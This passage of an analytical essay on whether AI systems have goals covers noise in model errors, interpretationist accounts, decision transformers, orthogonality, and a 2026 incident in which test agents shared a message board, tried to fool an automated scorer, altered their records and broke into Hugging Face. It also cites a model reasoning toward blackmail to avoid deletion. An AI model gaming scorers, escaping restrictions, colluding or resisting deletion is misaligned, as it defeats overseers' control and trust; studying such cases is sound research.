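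In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the writing competition results, possibly because completing the transfer brings about the preferred outcome directly, whereas a better essay does so only if a judge picks it and a sponsor keeps a promise. Perhaps these models' preferences influence the next step but not a longer chain of steps. Adding steps between the effort and the payment could test this.

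### Steady errors and noisy ones

If a model were steadily pursuing a wrong goal, one might expect its mistakes to point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error (bias² plus variance) the *error-incoherence*. Suppose a model writes a program many times and 30% of the versions pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the bias² is 0.7² = 0.49 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 30%. If 90% pass, the bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90%. A model that rarely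 fails can therefore have a high error-incoherence.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. Noise made up a larger share of their errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Long attempts were also noisier than short attempts at the same question, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models made less noisy errors on easy questions but tended to make noisier ones on the hardest questions, though this second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

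This is evidence against the idea that every mistake serves a hidden aim, but weaker evidence about whether models have wrong aims at all. A wrong answer to a chemistry question may serve no aim, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer may just have a false belief. An agent that reached the same wrong goal by a different route each time could also look noisy if the researchers measured the routes. A steady aim can coexist with a lot of noise. In the giraffe experiment, the individual estimates can vary widely while the good cause still shifts their average.

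### Interpreting a chatbot

Interpretationists ask which beliefs and desires make the best sense of all this behaviour. Dennett's observer treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Donald Davidson imagined a listener who hears a completely unknown language and has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. The listener can do this only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person would settle what that person believes and wants. He answered that, on the right interpretation, the person's actions are reasonable, and their beliefs and desires are the ones that someone with that life and evidence ought to have.

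All three attribute beliefs and desires together. A man who opens a fridge may want milk and believe there is some inside, or he may want to cool his face. We can usually tell which from what he does next. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

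On this view, a statement such as "I would prefer less poverty" has to be interpreted like any other behaviour. The assistant may want less poverty, or it may want to give the answer that people expect from a decent assistant. Either desire explains its forced choices, but the second more easily explains why a model does not write a better essay when doing so would bring about an outcome it prefers.

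One reason to doubt that chatbots have desires is that they seem to do so little. A rat pressing a lever affects the world in a way that a description of its wishes would not. A model that can only write text both states its preferences and acts on them by writing, so there is almost no difference between the two. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They add that some models now control robot arms, and that coding agents break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails.

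They also see reasons for caution about such agents. Users set the goals, most sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The objection they take most seriously is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They consider two replies. One is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that a single desire, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs.

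The first reply fits the model in the grid well, since it tried to reach G only for the length of a run. But a preference that lasts for one conversation is much less than the value system described in *Utility Engineering*. The second reply is hard to test, because almost any answer might please someone. Even the skewed giraffe estimates could fit it, since one Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the donation to go to the good cause. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether chatbots have desires.

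A stated want may also belong to a character that the model is portraying, as when an actor says on stage that he wants the crown. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to answer as a student who makes the most budget-friendly choice, price alone predicted every choice. Those choices don't show that Gemini itself wants to save money. The ordinary assistant could be a character too, and the only difference may be that training, rather than a prompt, assigned the role.

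In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. They compare some apparent deception by models to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it kept whining at an owner who was plainly sceptical, that would suggest the latter.

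A similar test would help with stated preferences, whether or not they belong to a character. An actor playing a thief doesn't steal from the audience. But if a character's wants determine which real payments an agent makes, and the agent tries another method when a payment fails, then on the functional account the agent cares where the money goes for as long as it plays the character.

### Goals as predictions

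On the reward-based account, an agent predicts what will happen and uses predicted reward to choose between the possibilities. A rival account treats the goal itself as a kind of prediction, without using reward to choose.

The *decision transformer*, a network design from 2021, shows how this could work. The network learns from records of past play. Each step in a record lists the total reward still to come, the situation and the action taken, and the network learns to predict the action. To make it play well, the user enters a high score as the reward still to come. The network then produces the action most likely to appear in a record with that score, without comparing plans or searching ahead. A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* (2026) notes that this gives decent results with little computation.

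A decision transformer can also go wrong in ways that a planner would not. Suppose its training records cover 1,000 trips by delivery robots. On 900 trips the robot took a short cut, which worked half the time, and on 100 it took a longer road, which always worked. Of the 550 successful trips, 450 used the short cut, so a decision transformer conditioned on success will take the short cut 82% of the time. A planner whose only goal was to deliver the parcel would always take the longer road.

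The decision transformer can also get causes wrong. If the recorded robots had a sensor that showed whether a door was locked, and used the door only when it was unlocked, then every recorded trip through it succeeded. A decision transformer without the sensor would head for the door and might find it locked. The commenter adds that the transformer's choices depend on hidden assumptions about how it will act later, and that removing this fault completely would require a search through possible futures, which would turn it back into a planner.

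This kind of prediction would explain much of the writing competition's results. A network that predicts text should produce a better essay when the prompt mentions a world-class essayist, just as a decision transformer plays better when given a high target score, but a promise to save certain lives is little evidence of how good the essay will be. The model could also make consistent forced choices by predicting what an assistant of its kind would say. Prediction can't be the whole explanation, because developers also train chat assistants with rewards, and those rewards may have caused some predicted outcomes to influence the model's choices in their own right.

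*Active inference*, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, applies the idea to living agents. An agent expects to observe certain things, such as a normal body temperature. When what it observes doesn't match, it can revise its beliefs, or it can act to make the expectation come true. In a simple version, the agent assigns each outcome o a preferred probability P(o) and chooses the plan with the highest expected value of ln P(o). Now suppose P(o) is proportional to exp(r(o)), where r(o) is the reward for that outcome. Then

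ln P(o) = r(o) − constant

and the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. If the parcel robot's rewards were 15 for a delivery and 10 for docking, it would "expect" the delivery e⁵, or about 148, times as strongly. (Full versions of the theory also favour plans that reduce uncertainty.)

The two accounts can recommend the same actions, but the agent still needs two separate sets of probabilities, one for what it prefers and one for what it thinks will happen. With only the second, a robot that learned that every route was blocked would stop expecting a delivery and so stop wanting one.

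Ngo distinguishes utility functions from what he calls *goal-models*. A goal-model represents how an agent wants the world to be, and he thinks of it as the same kind of thing as a world model. A utility function can score every possible world, but usually on a few simple features, while a goal-model covers much less in more detail. For example, an architect may know how the parts of a cathedral should fit together, yet be unable to say whether a 50% chance of one flawed design is better than a 70% chance of another.

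If Ngo is right, forced choices may create some of the preferences they seem to measure. An agent with a detailed picture of a good essay might have no preference about kayaks and poverty until someone made it choose. Ngo's idea works best when the agent is close to its goal and can correct its course along the way, as a rocket does. He accepts that a student who wants to run a large company must first choose between plans by their chances of success, as a planner does. He suggests that people make such choices to fit their picture of who they are. One commenter asked where these pictures come from, and another answered that they ultimately come from what the brain once rewarded. On that account, reward still matters as part of the agent's history.

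*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* applies the prediction account to language models and defines actions and goals without a reward function. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is something that the agent thinks probable and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. Sunrise is not a goal because, although it is probable, it doesn't depend on the agent.

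The essay's main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's research on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes behaved unethically in tests that it recognised as artificial. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to avoid deletion, and it reasoned that this "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay argues that an agent with stable preferences about deletion and blackmail would act on them whether or not the setting seemed artificial. That seems right, but an agent with a stable wish to do what the experimenters expected would also have behaved as Gemini did.

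A larger problem with the definition of a goal is that it excludes some goals and includes outcomes that aren't goals. As the essay admits, it excludes goals that the agent thinks are unlikely to be achieved, such as a young athlete's goal of winning an Olympic medal. It also includes side effects that the agent can predict. If the parcel robot is wide enough to scrape a door frame on every delivery, it can confidently predict the scrape, and the scrape depends on its actions, so the definition counts scraping the frame as one of its goals. The reward-based account avoids this mistake because the robot's reward model assigns 15 to the delivery and nothing to the scrape.

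A defender of self-prediction could answer that a goal is a prediction the agent acts to protect. If someone blocked the corridor, the robot would look for another way to the address, but if an engineer widened the door, it would not look for another frame to scrape. The same test applies to an assistant that says it would prefer certain lives to be saved. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, a better essay was supposed to make that outcome more likely, but the models did not write better essays.

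## Judging the motive of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' motives became a practical question, which investigators had to answer from the records of an unplanned event. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers could instead change a prompt or move a coin and see what an agent did next.

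The fullest study of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

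### What they wanted from Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of success. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. The best evidence for Wijk and colleagues' conclusion is the order of events. Within hours of setting up the message board, and about two days before the main attack, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and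 believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not run this check, so they could have passed by handing in the flag.

The agents already had the answers, but they thought they needed a way to make a pass look legitimate. Most of the activity on the message board before the attack was aimed at this. Agents tried to swap the programs for easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, or interfere with the scoring. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal details of the scorer. One agent that had coordinated much of the cheating also asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the test programs. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

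The agents used the message board to share the private data they found. The attack then faded, partly because the data contained nothing useful about the scorer. But many agents, including all the main coordinators, had also stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Nobody knows whether those agents would have lost interest too.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

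| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

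The model classified about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records of other runs. These figures are less informative than they seem, because an agent could want a record of another run either for its solution or for information about the scorer.

### Whether to believe what the agents wrote

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the classifying. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its classifications in detail. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack.

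Even a correct classification would show only what the agents wrote. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's reports about its motivation may not indicate what it will do. There are some reasons to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the models have had less pressure to make it look good. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their actions, but a search for agents planning to doctor their reasoning found none. The agents also wrote incriminating things. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

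Some agents' reasoning also matched what they did next. One had set up a script that, after its own run ended, would tell the others how the scorer behaved. It then reasoned that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit, and deleted the script minutes before submitting.

An agent's written reasoning can be sincere and still leave out causes of its behavior. An agent that joins an attack because hundreds of others have joined might not write that down, so the table may understate the influence of other agents. OpenAI plans to expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. This monitoring is better at revealing what an agent plans to do than why the plan appealed to it. It would also become less reliable if training taught models to leave out incriminating thoughts.

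### Four explanations

OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be right, because "solving the test" can mean doing what the instructions ask or getting the scorer to record a pass. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness. Faking a pass would not help an agent that cared about following those instructions, yet the agents put most of their joint effort before the attack into faking one.

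A reader of Cotra's post about the incident on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful for that. This explanation fits the evidence if completing the task means passing.

Curiosity is another possible motive. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines it as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. By that definition all 700 attackers were curious, including any that wanted the information only to pass. Curiosity is a rival explanation only if it means wanting information for its own sake. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Both a curious agent and one looking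 for a way to pass would do that.

The agents may also have followed one another's lead. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Participation rose sharply after one agent showed that an attack could work, but that would also have attracted agents that cared only about passing. Agents sometimes accepted the group's authority, which is better evidence of social influence. When one asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied.

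The behaviour can't have begun with agents following each other. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 8 May had a spreadsheet task that it could not complete without internet access. It tried to get round the restrictions on its own, days before any agents had a message board.

The four explanations make different predictions about situations that the incident did not provide:

| What the agent wants | It learns that it has passed | It gets a task it can solve honestly | The other agents abandon the attack |
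|---|---|---|---|
| To do the task as instructed | Still looks for an honest solution | Solves it | Makes no difference |
| To raise its score | Stops | Takes the easiest way to pass | Continues if the attack still looks useful |
| To satisfy its curiosity | Keeps exploring | Keeps exploring | Keeps exploring |
| To go along with the others | Stays as long as they do | Joins them anyway | Leaves too |

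### If the outcome had been assured anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this sort of comparison to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

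In simplified form, the condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as π would have made it]

Here π is what the agent does, π′ is an alternative, U is what the agent values and Y is the outcome in question. Y must also contain nothing unnecessary, so side effects such as the burnt car don't count as intended.

Suppose an agent with an impossible task values a pass at 10. It has a 50% chance of passing if it learns how the scorer works and a 10% chance otherwise. Attacking Hugging Face gives it a 25% chance of learning this, at a cost of 0.5 in effort. Its options are worth:

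- attacking: 10 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) − 0.5 = 1.5
- staying away: 10 × 0.1 = 1.0
- staying away, but learning about the scorer whenever the attack would have revealed it: 2.0
- staying away, but receiving the flag: 1.0, because it already has the flag

If the agent were guaranteed the information about the scorer, staying away would be better than attacking, so the agent intends to learn about the scorer. Attacking would still be better if the agent were guaranteed the flag, so it does not attack to get the flag.

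The real agents were in much the same position, since they could generate their flags and attacked anyway. This is strong evidence that they didn't want the flags, but some may still have wanted an honest solution, which they did not have. Many were already very confident that their tasks had no honest solution.

The definition also counts the means to an end as intended, so it doesn't show why the agents wanted the information. An experimenter could assure an agent that it would pass and see whether it still attacked. If it did, passing might still have been one of its reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, but wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. An agent might attack partly to pass and partly to help the other agents, and still attack to help them once it was sure to pass.

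A behavioural test of intention can also mislead because telling an agent that an outcome has already been achieved may change its behaviour for other reasons. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But naming the explosive may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent that it had passed could likewise make it suspect that someone was watching. Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches what an agent intends if the agent makes the best choice after every change and switches only when it gains by switching. Their proof may not cover the Hugging Face attackers, who often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

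### What training would have favoured

Redwood Research's *behavioral selection model* treats a motivation as a pattern that predicts behaviour, as interpretationists do, but adds an account of which patterns training would have strengthened. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one family of likely results, *fitness-seeking*, as motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeking agent. One wants reward for the whole episode, another wants only the reward that follows its current action, and a third wants developers to select it, so that it will have influence once deployed, even if this means giving up reward. Fixed habits, such as writing the expected answer into a program when a test is faulty, are not fitness-seeking.

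Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. An agent that wanted only reward for its own episode should have protected its own run. The volunteers often had little to lose, because they thought they had already failed. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But having little to lose doesn't explain why they helped. They seem to have cared, in the functional sense, about other agents' success as well as their own.

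An agent that wanted developers to select it should have worried about how it looked to them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and that when they discussed altering their records, they aimed to deceive the automated scorer. This is evidence against such a motive, unless the agents believed that the score alone would determine which agents were selected. A fixed habit is also unlikely to explain the agents' behavior, because they made new plans over several days and revised them as they learned more.

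The agents may have learned to cooperate during training. OpenAI says that the research model trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. If using the board raised scores, training could have strengthened a desire to pass, a tendency to help other agents and persistence in getting round obstacles together. We could not tell from the rewards which of these the model had learned, just as we could not tell from the rewards in CoinRun whether an agent had learned to seek the coin or the end of the level.

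But the timing does not show that using the board earned any reward, and the investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

Researchers could distinguish some of these motives without the training records by changing what a model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this approach to measure whether models seek reward. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the scorer accepts any correct flag, and another that the scorer checks how the agent got the flag. They would then give both copies the flag and a simulated message board. If the model wanted only to pass, the first copy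 should submit the flag at once and the second should keep looking for a way to fool the scorer. If the first copy stayed to explore or to help other agents on the board, it wanted something besides passing. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and closed it to researchers, so for now an outside team could try this only on other models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

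## Whether a planner's goal must be a good one

The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned skilfully for something their developers did not want. The parcel robot shows how little has to change for a planner to do this. Suppose an engineer negates every number in its reward model, so that it predicts −15 for a delivery and −10 for docking. Its options now score:

- dock: 0.9² × (−10) = −8.10
- delivery: 0.9⁴ × (−15) = −9.84
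- staying where it is: 0

The robot stays where it is. The planner's code is unchanged, and the robot has the same map as before, looks just as far ahead and still takes the plan with the highest score.

A robot opposed to deliveries may just look broken, because it can prevent its own deliveries by sitting still. Now suppose a second robot will deliver the parcel in four steps unless the first robot locks it in a cupboard, and the first robot predicts −15 for a delivery by either of them. Waiting scores −9.84 and locking the parcel away scores 0, so the first robot locks it away, using the same knowledge of doors and routes that once helped it make deliveries.

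Experience would normally correct a wrong prediction, but this one may persist because the robot revises its prediction for a delivery only after a delivery, and it now avoids them. Unless it sometimes moves at random, or the other robot delivers a parcel, it will never learn that deliveries still earn 15.

### A training run with the sign flipped

A similar mistake once happened by accident. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People compared possible continuations, a reward model learned to predict which ones they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards text that the reward model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the training also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted away from the way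 it originally wrote. In the ideal result of such training, the model continues a passage x with the text y with probability

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here ρ is the original model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either of two continuations, with rewards of 1 and −1. If β is 1, the trained model should write the first e² (about 7.4) times as often as the second.

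While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the penalty for drifting becomes a bonus. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still had to write natural English. In the formula, r becomes −r, and the model should write the second continuation 7.4 times as often as the first.

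The instructions had told raters to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They describe the result as "maximally bad output" and suggest that the raters should have had a way to stop the process.

Nobody has shown that this model planned, so the episode is evidence about training rather than planning. It shows that a process for finding the text people like best can just as readily find the text they like least. Accurate ratings made the result worse than careless ones would have, because the flipped process favored whatever people disliked, and accurate ratings identified that more precisely.

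### What a single bad planner proves

The negated robot and the tic-tac-toe searcher with the wrong sign show that planning does not logically imply a good goal. But both are very simple planners, so someone who thinks that intelligence eventually brings good goals can say that these two aren't intelligent enough.

The orthogonality thesis rules out this reply, because it holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any *final goal*, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. To defend the thesis, one needs a reason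 to think that an agent could understand people, morality and itself far better than we do and still want only to count sand.

Even that would not show that the planners people actually train will have bad goals. An agent can be possible but unlikely to be built, so predicting planners' goals also requires facts about training. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people worried about AI often slide from claiming that an unfriendly AI is possible to claiming that it is likely, or even certain. Bostrom himself notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it is easy to give an agent a chosen goal.

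The word "good" is ambiguous too. A goal can be good for the agent, good by its designers' standards, or morally good. If thieves build a parcel robot to carry stolen medicine, its goal is good by their standards but morally bad. A robot that avoids its dock will run out of charge, which is bad for the robot, if anything can be. The model with the flipped reward was a complete failure by its designers' standards, but it may have done little moral harm, since the researchers discovered the problem when training ended. An argument that intelligent agents will have goals that are good in one sense may give no reason to think those goals will be good in another.

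### Whether reasoning can correct an end

According to the orthogonality thesis, reasoning is a way of reaching ends that come from somewhere else. Immanuel Kant and his followers think that reasoning also applies to the ends. An agent that reasons about what to do can ask whether its strongest desire gives it a good reason to act, rather than simply acting on it, and it cannot answer by citing the desire again.

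In one of Kant's examples, a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing. So he cannot consistently want everyone to follow the principle he is acting on. He needs other people to be honest while he makes an exception for himself, and nothing about him justifies the exception. On this view, a planner that pursues a cruel goal brilliantly has not finished reasoning, because it has checked every step of its plan but not the goal itself.

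Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks, can argue from knowledge instead. A highly intelligent agent learns about most things, so it should learn moral facts too. If nobody can fully understand that cruelty is wrong without being moved to avoid it, then an agent that understood everything would be moved to avoid cruelty. Pain is perhaps the most persuasive example. A planner can take its own future pain into account even though it feels nothing now. If that pain matters, it is hard to see why pain in another mind should not. People's moral views also often change as they learn and reflect, apparently for the better, which would be surprising if intelligence had no bearing on goals.

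The best-known reply comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose the parcel robot learns that it would be wrong to deliver a certain parcel. This fact enters its world model, but the delivery still scores 9.84 unless something in the robot lowers the reward it predicts for doing wrong. The robot could learn every moral fact and still not predict less reward for wrong actions.

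A realist will answer that the robot has only stored a sentence and doesn't understand it. Bostrom therefore tries to defend the orthogonality thesis without relying on Hume. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent may have a stronger desire that overrides them. It may be extremely intelligent and yet never form those beliefs. Or its mind may be so alien that it contains nothing much like beliefs and desires.

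Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is less than many philosophers mean by "rationality". He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because he might be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Better planning would not reveal that his goal is bad for him. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* likewise presents the thesis as a narrower version of Hume's view, about the ability to solve problems rather than about reason in general.

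This definition protects the thesis from most of the Kantian argument, but an agent may be unable to become very good at prediction and planning without also gaining the ability to question its aims. Scientists have to question their assumptions, and that habit might extend to goals. If the two abilities could not be separated, and questioning a bad goal always led an agent to give it up, the orthogonality thesis would be false even on Bostrom's definition. The second condition seems harder to meet, because an agent that asks whether to keep counting sand has to judge the answer by some standard, and its existing standards may favour counting sand.

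### What consistency demands

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, criticises the orthogonality thesis without relying on moral facts. She distinguishes two forms of it. In the weak form, arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. In the strong form, giving an intelligent agent one goal is no harder than giving it another, apart from the difficulty of computing how to reach the goal. Taylor rejects the strong form, and also the opposite view that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not so much that every agent ends up wanting the same thing.

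One of Taylor's arguments uses a *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. It can pay three pennies, end up with what it started with, and then repeat the process. Intelligent agents should tend to get rid of such cycles, so Taylor finds it awkward to combine high intelligence with badly inconsistent values. If inconsistent values limit how intelligent an agent can be, even the weak form is in doubt.

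But an agent can pursue either a goal or its opposite consistently. The original parcel robot ranks delivery above docking and docking above doing nothing. The negated robot reverses the order, and neither ranking contains a cycle. The same holds when outcomes are uncertain, because multiplying a utility function by −1 reverses every preference and introduces no inconsistency. So avoiding money pumps benefits the agent, which stops wasting what it has, but doesn't make its goal morally better. Taylor says her thesis does not imply that superintelligent machines would be good.

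Consistency can do more for an agent that already has some decent concerns. Suppose a robot predicts a value of 15 for making a delivery and −20 for waking a child, but has never considered the two together. When it works out that ringing the doorbell at night will wake a child, it values the night delivery at −5 and waits until morning. If it had predicted only −4 for waking the child, the delivery would be worth 11 and it would ring the bell. If it had predicted 0, it would ring the bell however long it reflected.

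Taylor also argues that an agent's choices are not enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose one robot thinks a door is as likely to be open as shut, and values a delivery at 15 and docking at 10. It can deliver only if the door is open. Ignoring the discount for time, it rates going to the address at 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and docking at 10. A second robot thinks the door is open with probability 2/3, but values every outcome half as much when the door is open. It rates going to the address at 2/3 × 7.5 = 5, and docking at 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.67. The second robot would rate any option at two thirds of the first robot's figure, so the two always make the same choice. If different pairs of beliefs and values can produce the same choices, and intelligence changes beliefs, it seems arbitrary to say that intelligence does not change values.

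Taylor considers this argument weaker than the money-pump argument. It should trouble interpretationists most, because behaviour is their only evidence. If the robots were learners of the kind Byrnes describes, an engineer could look inside them to check which was which.

Taylor's argument from changes in how an agent understands the world also applies to such learners. An agent's values refer to things in its world model, and learning can reorganise that model. Suppose the parcel robot values having a parcel at its address, then learns that people move house. It has to decide whether it cares about the building or the recipient, and its old value doesn't settle which. Taylor knows of no satisfying general method for carrying values over from an old world model to a new one. She suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal at around human intelligence, and would look increasingly unnatural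 to a mind that thought in terms of more fundamental physics.

Thinking also reveals symmetries. For example, people who have thought a lot about personal identity more often accept that it doesn't depend on having the same atoms. An agent might come to see that its own pain and a stranger's differ only in whose they are, and extend its concern to the stranger. This comes close to Kant's objection to making an exception for oneself. But an agent that was indifferent to all pain, including its own, would also treat like cases alike.

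An agent that examines its values may also have the same reason to keep them as the grid-world agent that avoided its user. Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might change a goal because others want it to, or drop part of one that takes up more storage than it is worth. It might also want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. That wish would improve its goals, but only an agent that already values compassion would have that wish.

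Taylor guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values come within 3 degrees of pointing the same way, though she admits that it isn't clear what the number measures. Wei Dai commented on her essay that the values people give to AI matter as much as ever unless all superintelligent systems end up with the same ones. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a fully general system would take too many resources to build, so real designs will give up some generality to do particular things well. This makes some combinations of goals and abilities easier to build than others, but the goals in those combinations need not be good.

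### Ruthless by default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it, the artificial superintelligence (ASI) people will actually build would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

Byrnes starts from the abilities the system would need, such as running innovative companies for years or inventing new sciences. Random actions would never achieve this, so something must explain how the system finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, as the parcel robot does. Or it may imitate people who already know what to do, which he believes accounts for almost all the abilities of today's language models. Imitators are not ruthless by default,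 because they copy people who mostly aren't ruthless.

A planner takes into account only what its scoring covers. Suppose the parcel robot could save a step by driving through a flower bed. The short cut scores 0.9³ × 15 = 10.94 and the path scores 9.84, so the robot crushes the flowers, which its reward model leaves out. If the owners make it predict a reward of −2 for crushing flowers, which would happen on its second step, the short cut drops to 10.94 − 0.9² × 2 = 9.32 and the robot keeps to the path. But if the −2 comes only when someone sees the damage, a robot that understands this will drive through the flowers whenever nobody is watching.

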